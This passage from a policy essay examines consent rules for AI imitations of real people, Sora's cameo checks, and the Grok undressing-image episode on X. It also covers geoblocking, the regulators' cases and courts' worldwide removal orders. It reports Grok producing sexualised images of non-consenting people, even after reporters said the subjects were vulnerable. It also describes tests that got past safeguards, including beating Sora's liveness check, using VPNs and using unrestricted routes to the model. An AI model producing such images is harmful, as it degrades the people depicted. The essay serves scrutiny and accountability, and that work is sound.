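OpenAI decided that same month to close Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used, so the closure is not evidence that a consent rule drives customers away. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return. A Chinese summary of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora* (杨, 2026), describes talks between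 OpenAI and a film-technology start-up co-founded by the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora's research. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it did, someone other than OpenAI would have to guarantee OpenAI's promises about revocation.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes in general terms how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found more emphasis in the highest-ranking rules on not exposing private personal information and not violating applicable laws. Neither principle settles the minister's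 case, because her face is not private information and a duty to obey applicable law leaves open which country's law applies.

### How a provider checks consent

A consent rule requires proof that the person agreeing is the person depicted. To create a cameo, Sora users recorded a short video in which they turned their head and read out numbers, which made it harder to enrol with somebody else's photograph. In October 2025 Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so had a commercial interest in the result, said it had beaten this check within a day using imitations of well-known people. The weakness is plausible because generative AI can also fake the video used for the check.

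An attestation is much weaker. When a user ticks a box to declare that his former girlfriend agreed to a video, the provider still does not know whether she did. The declaration may help the provider in court and may make an honest user reconsider.

Next, the provider stores the permission in a registry. Sora users could reserve their double for themselves, share it with people they approved or with mutual followers, or open it to everyone. Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer, opened his to everyone. For each request, the system checks the registry to see whether the user may depict the people involved.

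Names make this easy, but a user can upload a picture without naming anyone. The system must then compare faces. Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, x for the new picture and y for the enrolled person, and declares a match if

s(x, y) ≥ τ

where s measures how similar the lists are and τ is a threshold that the provider chooses. A higher threshold confuses fewer strangers with each other but misses more genuine matches, for example when the person has grown a beard. Voice matching works in a similar way and has trouble with short or noisy recordings.

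The size of the registry matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Checking a user against his own enrolment will almost never confuse him with somebody else. But if the system searches a registry of a million people, an unregistered face has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, assuming the comparisons are independent (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63). False matches are more likely between relatives, and most face recognition cannot tell identical twins apart.

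Better software also cannot settle whose consent is needed when two people look or sound alike. In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson objected that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like hers. OpenAI stopped offering the voice but said it had hired a different actress, who had used her natural voice. That actress had consented to the use of her voice. If resemblance alone gave Johansson a veto, she could stop the other actress from licensing her own voice. A provider can look for evidence of intent to imitate, such as a prompt that names the star, but intent is often hidden.

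Matching is only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from April 2026, describes checks on the request, on uploaded pictures and on the finished image. OpenAI reported that in its tests of Sora 2, the output check stopped 98.4% of unsafe nude or sexual material that used a person's likeness and wrongly blocked a small share of harmless material. The test used deliberately hostile prompts, so ordinary users would get unsafe material past the check less often. The published results include no separate rate for non-sexual imitations made without consent, which were the problem in Cranston's case.

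At a large enough scale, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put weekly output at more than 3 billion images. If one image in a thousand needed a consent check and one check in a thousand was wrong, there would be about 3,000 mistakes a week.

Revoking consent does not remove copies that have already left the service. If Paul changed his mind, the provider could stop new videos and delete existing ones from its own feed, but a copy saved on somebody's phone would remain.

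### The biometric cost

The choice between opt-in and opt-out also determines whose biometric data the provider must keep. To recognise people who have opted out in users' uploads, the provider needs a reference picture or voice sample of each of them, so the people who want least to do with the company have to give it this data. An opt-in registry holds only volunteers' faces, and the provider can refuse every other uploaded face without identifying it. This protects privacy better but also blocks harmless pictures of consenting friends who never enrolled.

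Even a registry of volunteers affects outsiders if the system searches it, because the software must measure a stranger's face to check whether she is enrolled. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, which generally requires explicit consent or another specific ground. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a scan of face geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. So a provider may need separate consents for the depiction and the check, and the second may depend on where the person lives.

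A leaked faceprint stays useful to a thief for years because the victim can't change it like a password. A provider can reduce the risk by comparing an upload only with the account holder's own enrolled faceprint and deleting the measurement afterwards.

*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that constrain the model instead, including training it to forget a concept such as a particular identity. If the model can no longer draw the minister from her name, the company doesn't need a face search for that request. But this training does little to stop a user who uploads her photograph, and changing the model's weights is a poor way to apply a permission that she can grant or withdraw in a minute.

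### Permission with conditions

A plain yes or no is a crude form of consent, because the minister might agree to a student comedy but refuse an advertisement. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that AI systems check such conditions each time they receive a request. The researchers, all at Sony AI, designed the system mainly for music and other creative work, but it also covers faces and voices.

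In this design, one software agent identifies what the user wants and which people or works the request refers to. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry and compares the request with the stored conditions, which may cover purpose, audience, platform and time. Generation starts only if the request meets every condition. Anyone missing from the registry counts as having refused. People in the registry can change or withdraw their terms and see who has asked to use their likeness or work.

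Hutiri and colleagues illustrate this with the singer Grimes, who has let others use her voice under published terms. A user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. Grimes allows her voice to be used with a user's own material but not with someone else's song, so the system refuses and suggests an original song instead. A system that checked only whether she had opted in would have generated the cover.

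The design leaves a gap for private people because it treats a user's own photograph or recording as original material for which consent is implicit. This makes sense for a songwriter's demo, but a photographer who owns a snapshot of the schoolteacher can't consent to the use of her face. A provider that applied the design to likeness would need her consent as well as the photographer's.

Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how accurate such checks would be, and that users may try to trick the checks. They also leave open who should run the registry, how it would operate across legal systems and what happens when several people give conflicting instructions. Such conflicts are common in group scenes. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a given use, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

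### A company without a mandate

Critics of private rules object that a company is making law for people who never chose it. OpenAI introduced or changed its rule on likeness four times between March 2025 and March 2026, without a vote or a public hearing. The changes of October 2025 followed complaints from a famous family, an actor, a union and talent agencies, but no one spoke for private individuals such as a schoolteacher. OpenAI also has its own interests, and the October 2025 Model Spec lists protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals (OpenAI, 2025).

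A defender can reply that the provider has to choose some rule, and that consent leaves each decision to the person with the most at stake, so the company does not judge whose dignity matters or which joke is worth telling. A legislature can also overrule the company at any time, as Denmark and the US Congress are trying to do, while a law binds users whichever app they choose.

This is a good defence of the rule for private people, whose consent would be the obvious starting point in most systems. But whoever sets the default and the exceptions still makes the important decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". For likeness, that would mean announcing changes before they take effect, giving reasons and letting both users and the people depicted appeal to someone outside the company.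 Meta has a partial model in its Oversight Board, which it funds but does not direct. In 2024 the board reviewed an altered clip of Joe Biden and called Meta's policy on manipulated video incoherent, and Meta rewrote the policy. Such outside review improves a private rule but does not give it a democratic mandate.

### The minister's veto

If the minister's consent is required, she will usually refuse videos that ridicule her, but she may well approve a flattering one, such as a video of her rescuing a dog. Judge Mendez objected to a similar bias towards flattery in California's election law. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from producing the same bias.

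Conditional consent does not protect satire, because a politician can exclude exactly the uses that satire needs. In October 2025 Peebles told Sora users that they could, for example, give an instruction to keep their double out of political commentary. By March 2026 users could also choose a setting that limited "embarrassing situations". Both restrictions are reasonable for a private person, but a satirist could hardly work under them.

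The rule covers only realistic imitations, so the user can still have the minister drawn as a cartoon, write the song or hire an impressionist. Much political satire has always worked this way. This only partly answers the objection, because Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris depended on the likeness of the voice. An opt-out list would give the minister the same veto, but later.

A better answer is an exception for clearly labelled satire about the public conduct of people who hold or seek public office, with sexual images excluded. Jang's worry about deciding who is important enough applies less here, because holding office, unlike fame, is a matter of public record. The exception would not cover satire of powerful people outside politics, such as the heads of AI companies, and the rule would no longer fit in one sentence. The provider would also have to recognise satire and bring back a location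 check for China, where the labelled clip is probably unlawful. These drawbacks seem acceptable for political speech, because without the exception officials could decide who may use their likeness to criticise them.

### Refusing what local law allows

A consent rule also stops Americans from making some content that American law allows. OpenAI endorsed creative freedom in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which said AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". A user who is refused a harmless birthday video of a favourite singer may reasonably ask whom the rule protects.

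The usual reply is that the legal freedom to make something doesn't entitle anyone to a company's help in making it. Newspapers routinely reject lawful cartoons. A consent requirement also depends on the relationship between the user and the person shown, so it isn't arbitrary in the way a ban on a viewpoint would be.

This reply is weaker if all the large providers adopt the same rule, because the American then has few alternatives. But the schoolteacher is well protected only if most of them adopt it, as was true of the strictest common rule. A provider therefore has a stronger case for requiring consent everywhere when a request depicts a private person or is for a sexual image or an advertisement than when a citizen wants to mock the government.

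## Does blocking by country protect the person depicted?

In January 2026, X used a country block for some sexual images of real people, although countries' laws differ less over such images than over satire. The images came from Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, which is available on its own website and app and inside X, where it also has a public account that replies to posts. This case is the main public evidence on whether a country block protects the people depicted or only the company's legal position.

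### The images and X's response

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests to undress them, and the Grok account publicly posted the altered pictures. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total at no fewer than 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which is more than two per second.

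CCDH classified a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted over eleven days, then scaled up the result. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites CCDH's figure for children and writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. "At least" is too firm, because the estimate rests on about 100 pictures in the sample and sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. In addition, no court has classified the images.

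AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, separately examined more than 20,000 Grok images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that more than half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be minors. Neither AI Forensics nor CCDH could establish how many images showed a real person who had not agreed. CCDH looked at finished images without the requests behind them, so its total may include invented people and users who edited pictures of themselves.

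Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did the same the next day. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. A national block stops people inside the country from using the tool, regardless of who is depicted. Indonesia's block protected an Indonesian woman from users in Jakarta, but someone in Ohio could still use Grok to make images of her.

On 14 January X announced two restrictions, which many reports treated as one. The first applied to all users worldwide and barred the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The second was a geoblock based on the law of the user's country. X said it would stop all users from making pictures of real people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing, through the Grok account or in Grok's tab on X, wherever making them was illegal. X did not say that either restriction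 applied to Grok's own website or app.

X never named the blocked countries or the laws it had in mind. The choice of laws matters because many countries punish sharing an intimate image but not making one. Ofcom (2026) noted in its 3 February statement that creating or requesting such an image would become unlawful only on 6 February. If X read "illegal" literally, its geoblock on generation may not have covered Britain in January.

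### Tests after 14 January

Journalists and researchers began checking within hours. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported a check by the Associated Press. Reuters ran a larger test in two rounds, published in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. AI Forensics studied what other people had asked Grok to make. Desmarais described its findings for Euronews in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, along with a single request that Euronews made itself.

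| Check | Date in January 2026 | Users' location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 15 | California for one account, otherwise not stated | Editing still available to free users; images of people in bikinis from the California account |
| Reuters, first round | 14–16 | US and UK | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases |
| AI Forensics | 19 | Not stated | An "overwhelming" majority of 2,000 conversations showed nudity or sexual activity |
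| Euronews | 20 | Not stated | Grok refused |
| Reuters, second round | 27–28 | US and UK | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases |

For the Reuters test, nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and claimed that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

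In 31 of the 45 first-round requests that succeeded, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One London reporter described a male colleague as shy about his body and then as a survivor of childhood abuse, and Grok still produced more extreme pictures of him. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

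The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time. A provider can therefore block this kind of request without knowing where the user is. The reporters' requests made the lack of consent plain, so the comparison doesn't show how the three would treat a user who lies about consent or doesn't mention it.

Grok's compliance fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds. X did not say whether it had changed anything, and with so few requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Some requests were also follow-ups in the same conversation, so the samples are less informative than their size suggests. Reuters did find that the Grok account was no longer publicly producing sexualised pictures in the large numbers it had before.

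The test provides much less evidence about the geoblock. Reuters combined the results from the two countries, so the total could be the same even if Grok blocked every request in Britain and fulfilled every request in America. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which kept their requests outside the clearest prohibitions. A bikini picture made in January may have been lawful in both countries, in which case Grok could have produced it even if the geoblock worked exactly as X described.

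Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Of the 24 requests that failed over both rounds, only seven produced a message describing the request as inappropriate. Others got no response, a generic error or a picture of somebody else. A user who sees an error message cannot tell whether a location rule, a content filter or an overloaded server caused it.

The Associated Press result from California has the same limitation, because X had promised to geoblock the images only where they were illegal. It does contradict another announcement X made at the time, that only paying subscribers could create or edit images.

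### The regulators' cases

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom called them a welcome development but kept the case open. The British law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, expected the geoblock to reduce the risk of further breaches of British law. It may well do so, but a British woman would still be exposed to users in other countries.

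On 3 February Ofcom described a gap in the Online Safety Act. The act covers images that users share with one another or find through a search service. If someone makes a picture privately with a chatbot that does not search the web, the act applies only if the picture is pornographic, and then it requires only age checks. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone Grok service. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom's conclusion was narrower, because it was still considering a case against xAI over age checks.

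Later that month Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X. In February and March its researchers were to use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices to record what the service did (Ofcom, *Transparency notice*, 2023, since updated). Ofcom has not published the results. The audit could show whether British users could still make the images on X, but it did not include the standalone service.

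In the latest step, on 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the part about protecting children from pornography, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom staff had found that some pornography behind age checks was visible to unverified accounts. X corrected the fault, which had no direct link to the Grok reports. Ofcom has made no finding on the images. It plans another update before the end of 2026, and can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

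On 16 February, City AM reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer planned to bring AI chatbots under the act in response to the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already opened an investigation on 3 February. It covers X and xAI, and both the development and use of Grok, so the regulator can examine the service that Ofcom could not.

The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The law firm RPC explains in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* that opening the case takes away national regulators' power to act on the same suspected breaches. Women in 27 countries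 therefore depend on one decision, which the Commission had not made by 3 December.

Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok, in each of its three variants, is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. If the Commission agrees, X could not leave an integrated image generator out of its reports by treating it as a separate product. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while the service grew to an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

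Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU under the GDPR, opened an inquiry into the images on 17 February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data in this way, built in data protection from the start and assessed the risks beforehand. No press report of a decision had appeared by early December. In November the regulator got X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered by its agent, Grok Bot, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites Politico. The regulator's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, covers its talks with several technology companies. Both steps concern training data, so they don't advance the inquiry into the images.

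California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of X's announcement, and India sent X a formal notice that it had failed in its legal duties. In March, according to Le Monde, French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Eleven months after the images spread, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law or published a finding on whether the geoblock worked.

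### A wrong location

A country block fails if the provider places the user in the wrong country. Such errors are rare when users aren't disguising their location. MaxMind, which sells one of the most widely used IP address databases, has put its own accuracy at 99.8% for countries. In 2017 Gharaibeh and colleagues tested four databases on the addresses of internet routers and found that they placed only about 80% to 90% of them in the right country. Routers are harder to locate than household connections, so the true rate for ordinary users is probably much closer to MaxMind's figure.

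Even with 99.8% accuracy, a service with 83.5 million users would place about 167,000 of them in the wrong country. Many of these errors would do no harm, because the two countries would have the same rule and few users want to make such pictures.

People who deliberately disguise their location are a larger problem. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a connection through another computer, often in another country, and millions of people use one for work or privacy. In a 2024 court dispute over country blocks on X, Australia's online safety regulator said that a quarter of Australians used one. Daily use is much lower. In its *Online Nation* report for 2025, Ofcom put the number of daily VPN users in the UK at about 650,000 before pornography sites had to start checking ages that July. The number rose above 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to about 900,000 by November.

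Ofcom's figures show that a national rule can lead people to hide their location. They don't show how many VPN users chose a foreign server, or how many wanted to make a picture of someone else. A provider therefore cannot use a location database's general error rate as the failure rate of its block. A man determined to humiliate a former girlfriend has more reason than the average user to disguise his location, so the block probably fails most often against people like him.

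### A second route to the same model

Users did not have to disguise their location to get around Grok's early restrictions, because X had applied its new rules to only some of the products that used the model. AI Forensics found that after X restricted the public account, users could still make sexual images through Grok's own website and its separate image and video tool. The Associated Press found the editing function available by other routes on the morning after the announcement.

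This is easier to correct than a wrong location because the provider controls every route to a model that runs on its own servers. It can apply the rule once, where all requests reach the model, instead of separately in each product. The law may discourage this. As Ofcom read British law in February, some duties applied to a picture that users could share on X but not to the same picture in a private chat on Grok's own service. A provider that follows the law product by product could therefore comply while leaving the private route open.

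Once somebody has saved the file, how they got it makes little difference to the person depicted. A pupil who makes a picture of the schoolteacher in a private chat can send it to the whole class through another app a minute later.

### Pictures from abroad

A block on users in Denmark does not stop a user in Ohio from uploading a photograph of a Danish woman. Rachel Morrogh, who heads the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, raised this objection the day after X's announcement, in the Law Society Gazette's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026). She said people in countries without the block could presumably still alter pictures of people in countries where doing so was illegal. She gave no count of such cases, and nobody has published one.

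The size of the problem depends on where the makers are. Let h be the share of unwanted images of a country's residents that users in the same country make, and b the share of those that the block stops. If users abroad carry on as before, the block prevents a share of

h × b

of all the images. Suppose that b is 0.9. If 95% of the people who would misuse the schoolteacher's face live in Denmark, because they are pupils, colleagues or former partners, the block prevents about 86% of the images. For a film star with only a tenth of such users in her own country, it prevents 9%. Both values of h are invented, but the difference between the two women is probably real. A country block suits private people whose likely abusers live nearby much better than it suits celebrities.

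That qualifies Morrogh's objection but does not remove it, because h × b describes only one service. If a blocked user turns to another tool, the benefit is smaller. The EU's ban on AI tools for making intimate images without consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is now a large-scale test of this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the ban's wording, which is limited to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. It would therefore probably not cover most of the bikini pictures that Reuters obtained.

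Research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, found that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still reachable from the EU on the first afternoon of the ban. The tenth, which had apparently gone, was subject to Estonian law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) adds that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, and visits don't measure how many images were made. But if every site blocked every European user, about 32 million monthly visits would continue, and any of those visitors could upload a European woman's photograph.

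The AI Act may reach further than a block on European users, because it also covers providers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU. If a user in Ohio sent a fake nude picture to the schoolteacher's employer in Aarhus, the provider could have broken EU law even though the request came from the United States. No regulator has yet brought such a case under the new ban, and collecting a fine from a small foreign site would be difficult.

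### Models that anyone can download

A provider cannot apply a location check to copies of the model that run on other people's computers, and it cannot withdraw those copies if a country's law changes.

In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. One person may have downloaded several variants, and some people wanted harmless portraits, but the count also leaves out variants outside public collections. Civitai, a website that hosted most of the variants, banned models of real people in May 2025. The ban reduced the supply of new copies but did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

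A hosted service that refuses to undress people in photographs still prevents many images, although some argue that downloadable models make such filters pointless. Most people do not install a model. Free tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years before the surge of Grok images on X, which began after a large platform made the process as easy as writing a reply and published the results for everyone to see. This supports refusing the request, which works in Ohio as well as in Denmark.

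### A test that would settle the matter

Collecting the missing evidence would not cost much money. Testers in perhaps 20 countries would send identical requests on the same days, using local connections and the same type of account. They would repeat the requests through every product that uses the model. Like the Reuters reporters, they would use photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. The requests should include political mockery and advertisements as well as sexual images, because a provider may geofence some kinds of depiction better than others. Testers could not lawfully request sexual images of children, so only the authorities and the provider could check whether the blocking covers them.

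The provider would have to publish its rule table beside the results, listing the action it intends for each country and each kind of request, so that anyone could compare the intended action with the actual one. Without the table, an image produced in London could mean that the block failed or that the provider had never blocked Britain. If 60 independent requests from a supposedly blocked country were all refused, that would be strong evidence that the failure rate there was below 5%, because a block that failed one time in 20 would refuse all 60 less than 5% of the time.

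Such a test would measure location errors among honest users and second routes to the model. Estimating h would also require complaints or police reports that record where both the maker and the victim lived. X's logs could supply some of the missing information on users' locations. The European Commission ordered X, before it opened its case, to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). Unless the Commission extends that order, it could expire before anyone outside X has used the records to check the geoblock.

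## How far one country's order reaches

Even a country block that works perfectly may not satisfy a judge. A Danish court that found the singing-minister clip unlawful could order the provider to block it in Denmark. It could also try to issue a global order, which a court or regulator intends to take effect in every country. The American in Ohio would then be subject to the Danish ruling, whatever policy the provider had chosen.

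Courts have argued since 2000 over how far one country's order reaches, nearly always in cases about posts, videos, auction pages or search results. They have mainly weighed how well a local block works, whether other countries would also consider the conduct wrongful, where the material came from, how far the order interferes with other states, and whether anyone could enforce it abroad.

### How well a local block works

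In 2000 Yahoo's American auction site carried Nazi memorabilia, which it is an offence to display in France. Two French groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the Union of Jewish Students, sued in Paris. In May a judge ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo replied that it could not tell French visitors from others, so it could obey only by removing the items for everyone.

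In *Interim Court Order* (2000), the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, recorded how three experts tested that claim. About 87% of people who went online from home used a member of the French access providers' association, and about 79% of connections through those members had recognisably French addresses. Multiplying these figures gives about 69%, so the experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users. Two of them, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, thought a filter could succeed nearly 90% of the time if Yahoo also asked visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that visitors could lie. He also asked why users worldwide should have to answer a question because of a French order.

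Gomez did not accept that the task was impossible, since Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French. On 20 November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. He accepted a block that would miss roughly one French visitor in ten and did not require Yahoo to make anything unavailable to Americans. In January 2001 Yahoo nevertheless banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, although it denied that the French case was the reason.

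The EU's Court of Justice set a similar standard in *Google v CNIL* (2019). The case concerned the right to delisting, which lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. Google had removed such results only from its European sites, and later offered to hide them from anyone searching in the country of the person who had asked. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, wanted them removed from every version of Google.

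The court held that EU law requires delisting on the search engine's versions for all member states, together with measures that prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through another version. EU law does not require worldwide delisting, because many countries have no right to delisting or balance privacy against access to information differently. But a national authority may order it after weighing the two interests by its own country's standards. France's highest administrative court still annulled the French regulator's €100,000 fine on Google in March 2020, because no French statute authorised delisting beyond the EU.

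A country block can pass the test of serious discouragement even if people can get around it with a VPN. The test suits searches for old newspaper articles better than sexual deepfakes, because someone who wants to make a deepfake may be determined enough to use a VPN.

### Whether other countries see the same wrong

Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide blocking order against Google in *Google v Equustek* (2017). According to Tomlinson's *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions, Supreme Court upholds worldwide Google blocking injunction* (2017), Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its former distributor Datalink of selling counterfeit versions of its product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved the goods to new pages, and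 most of its buyers were outside Canada.

On 28 June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, 7–2, an injunction requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm because the internet's "natural habitat is global" (quoted in Gowling WLG, *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction*). The two dissenting judges doubted that the order would work, since buyers could still find the sites by other means, and objected that Google itself had done nothing wrong.

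The order was easier to justify because most countries prohibit the sale of counterfeits, so the majority saw little risk of suppressing something another country valued. If Google could show that complying would break a foreign law, it could ask the Canadian courts to change the order.

Gomez had made a similar claim when he called a ban on Nazi symbols a moral imperative "shared by all democratic societies". He was wrong about the law in at least the United States, where the auctions were lawful. Judges tend to overestimate how widely other countries share their own country's rule, and a provider's lawyers can usually check such a claim by looking up a few statutes. A claim that all democracies ban mockery of a minister would clearly be false, whereas the same claim about fake advertisements featuring a living actor would be close to true.

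### Where the material came from

The Delhi High Court found a way to decide where its order would apply without considering other countries' views. Swami Ramdev, an Indian yoga teacher with a large consumer goods business, sued Facebook, Google, YouTube and Twitter over videos that repeated allegations from a book about him. Another Delhi judge had already stopped the sale of the book until its publisher removed those allegations. The platforms agreed to block the videos in India but refused to remove them elsewhere.

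In *Swami Ramdev & Anr. vs Facebook, Inc. & Ors* (23 October 2019), Justice Prathiba M. Singh ordered the platforms to remove all listed videos worldwide if they were uploaded from an Indian IP address. For listed videos uploaded from abroad, the platforms only had to block access in India. Ramdev could notify the platforms of further copies, but he would have to return to court if they disagreed that a copy was unlawful.

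Singh based the distinction on India's Information Technology Act. The Act protects a platform from liability for its users' material only if the platform removes the material from "that resource" after a court ruling. Since the Act defines a computer resource to include a network, she concluded that a platform must remove a video uploaded from India from the whole network to which it was uploaded. If a video was uploaded from abroad, the unlawful act was showing it in India, which a block there would end.

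Singh also argued that Indians could get round a local block with a VPN or by visiting a foreign version of the site. But they could get round a block on videos uploaded from abroad in the same ways, and she accepted a local block for those. Her rule therefore depends on the idea that India may control what people publish from its territory, and it gives Ramdev little practical protection against a critic who uploads from London.

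Two judges admitted Facebook's appeal and remarked that no court had yet decided the issues, according to Bar and Bench's *Global disabling of social media posts*. They refused to suspend the order but also ruled out contempt proceedings for ignoring it, so the platforms have had little reason to obey. SFLC.in's *Facebook, Inc. Vs. Swami Ramdev & Ors*, a case page from an Indian digital rights group, listed the appeal for 10 July 2025. No report of a judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

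Indian celebrities continue to win orders against AI imitations. Court Book's *Delhi High Court orders takedown of AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ramdev returned to the Delhi High Court over deepfake videos, false endorsements and parody accounts, and obtained an interim injunction against unidentified people and several platforms on 18 February 2026. Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev versus John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026) mentions Google's lawyers, but the judge made the order without hearing from the people behind the accounts. Such interim orders are weak authority for worldwide removal, however broadly a judge words them. The 2019 judgment is still the leading Indian ruling on worldwide removal, and its future depends on the appeal.

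### Respect for other states

Comity is the respect that states owe to one another's authority. Facebook's counsel relied on it in Delhi, arguing that if national courts could remove material worldwide, online speech everywhere would have only as much protection as the most restrictive country allows. Twitter's counsel added that this could also harm India, because foreign judges might apply weaker speech protections to what Indians publish.

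An Australian court accepted much the same argument in 2024. On 15 April, a man stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon near Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts that contained an 11-second video of the attack. X blocked the posts for users with Australian network addresses. The commissioner wanted them hidden from everybody because Australians with a VPN could still watch the video. On 22 April, she obtained a temporary injunction requiring X to hide the posts from all users.

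Three weeks later the same judge, Geoffrey Kennett (2024), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, refused to extend it. He agreed with the commissioner that the statute protects everyone physically in Australia, including people who use a VPN, so X's block was incomplete. But he did not think the law could reasonably require X to close that gap by hiding the posts worldwide. Governments ordinarily regulate what X shows people in their own countries, and a worldwide order would have let a regulator in Sydney decide what millions of people with no connection to Australia could see.

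In *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing* (2024), the eSafety Commissioner replied with the good point that X removes posts worldwide whenever its own policies require it, and resisted only when Australian law did. Singh had used the same point against the platforms in Delhi, and Gomez had noted that Yahoo already banned auctions of human organs and live animals. Kennett answered that X could reasonably have chosen to remove the video everywhere without breaking American law, but that this did not show what the statute could compel. His distinction matters for a provider with a worldwide consent rule, because the rule proves that the provider can refuse a clip everywhere, and some judges will treat that as a reason to order it to do so.

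Kennett was interpreting one statute at an early stage of the case, and he left open what would happen if Parliament clearly authorised worldwide removal. The commissioner dropped the case in June 2024. A week before the ruling, Svantesson (2024) wrote in *Global content orders* that Australia's record on the geographical scope of such orders was mixed. In 1999 a judge in New South Wales refused to restrain a website because that would have imposed the state's defamation law on every other country. In 2017 another judge in the same court ordered Twitter to remove leaked business information everywhere.

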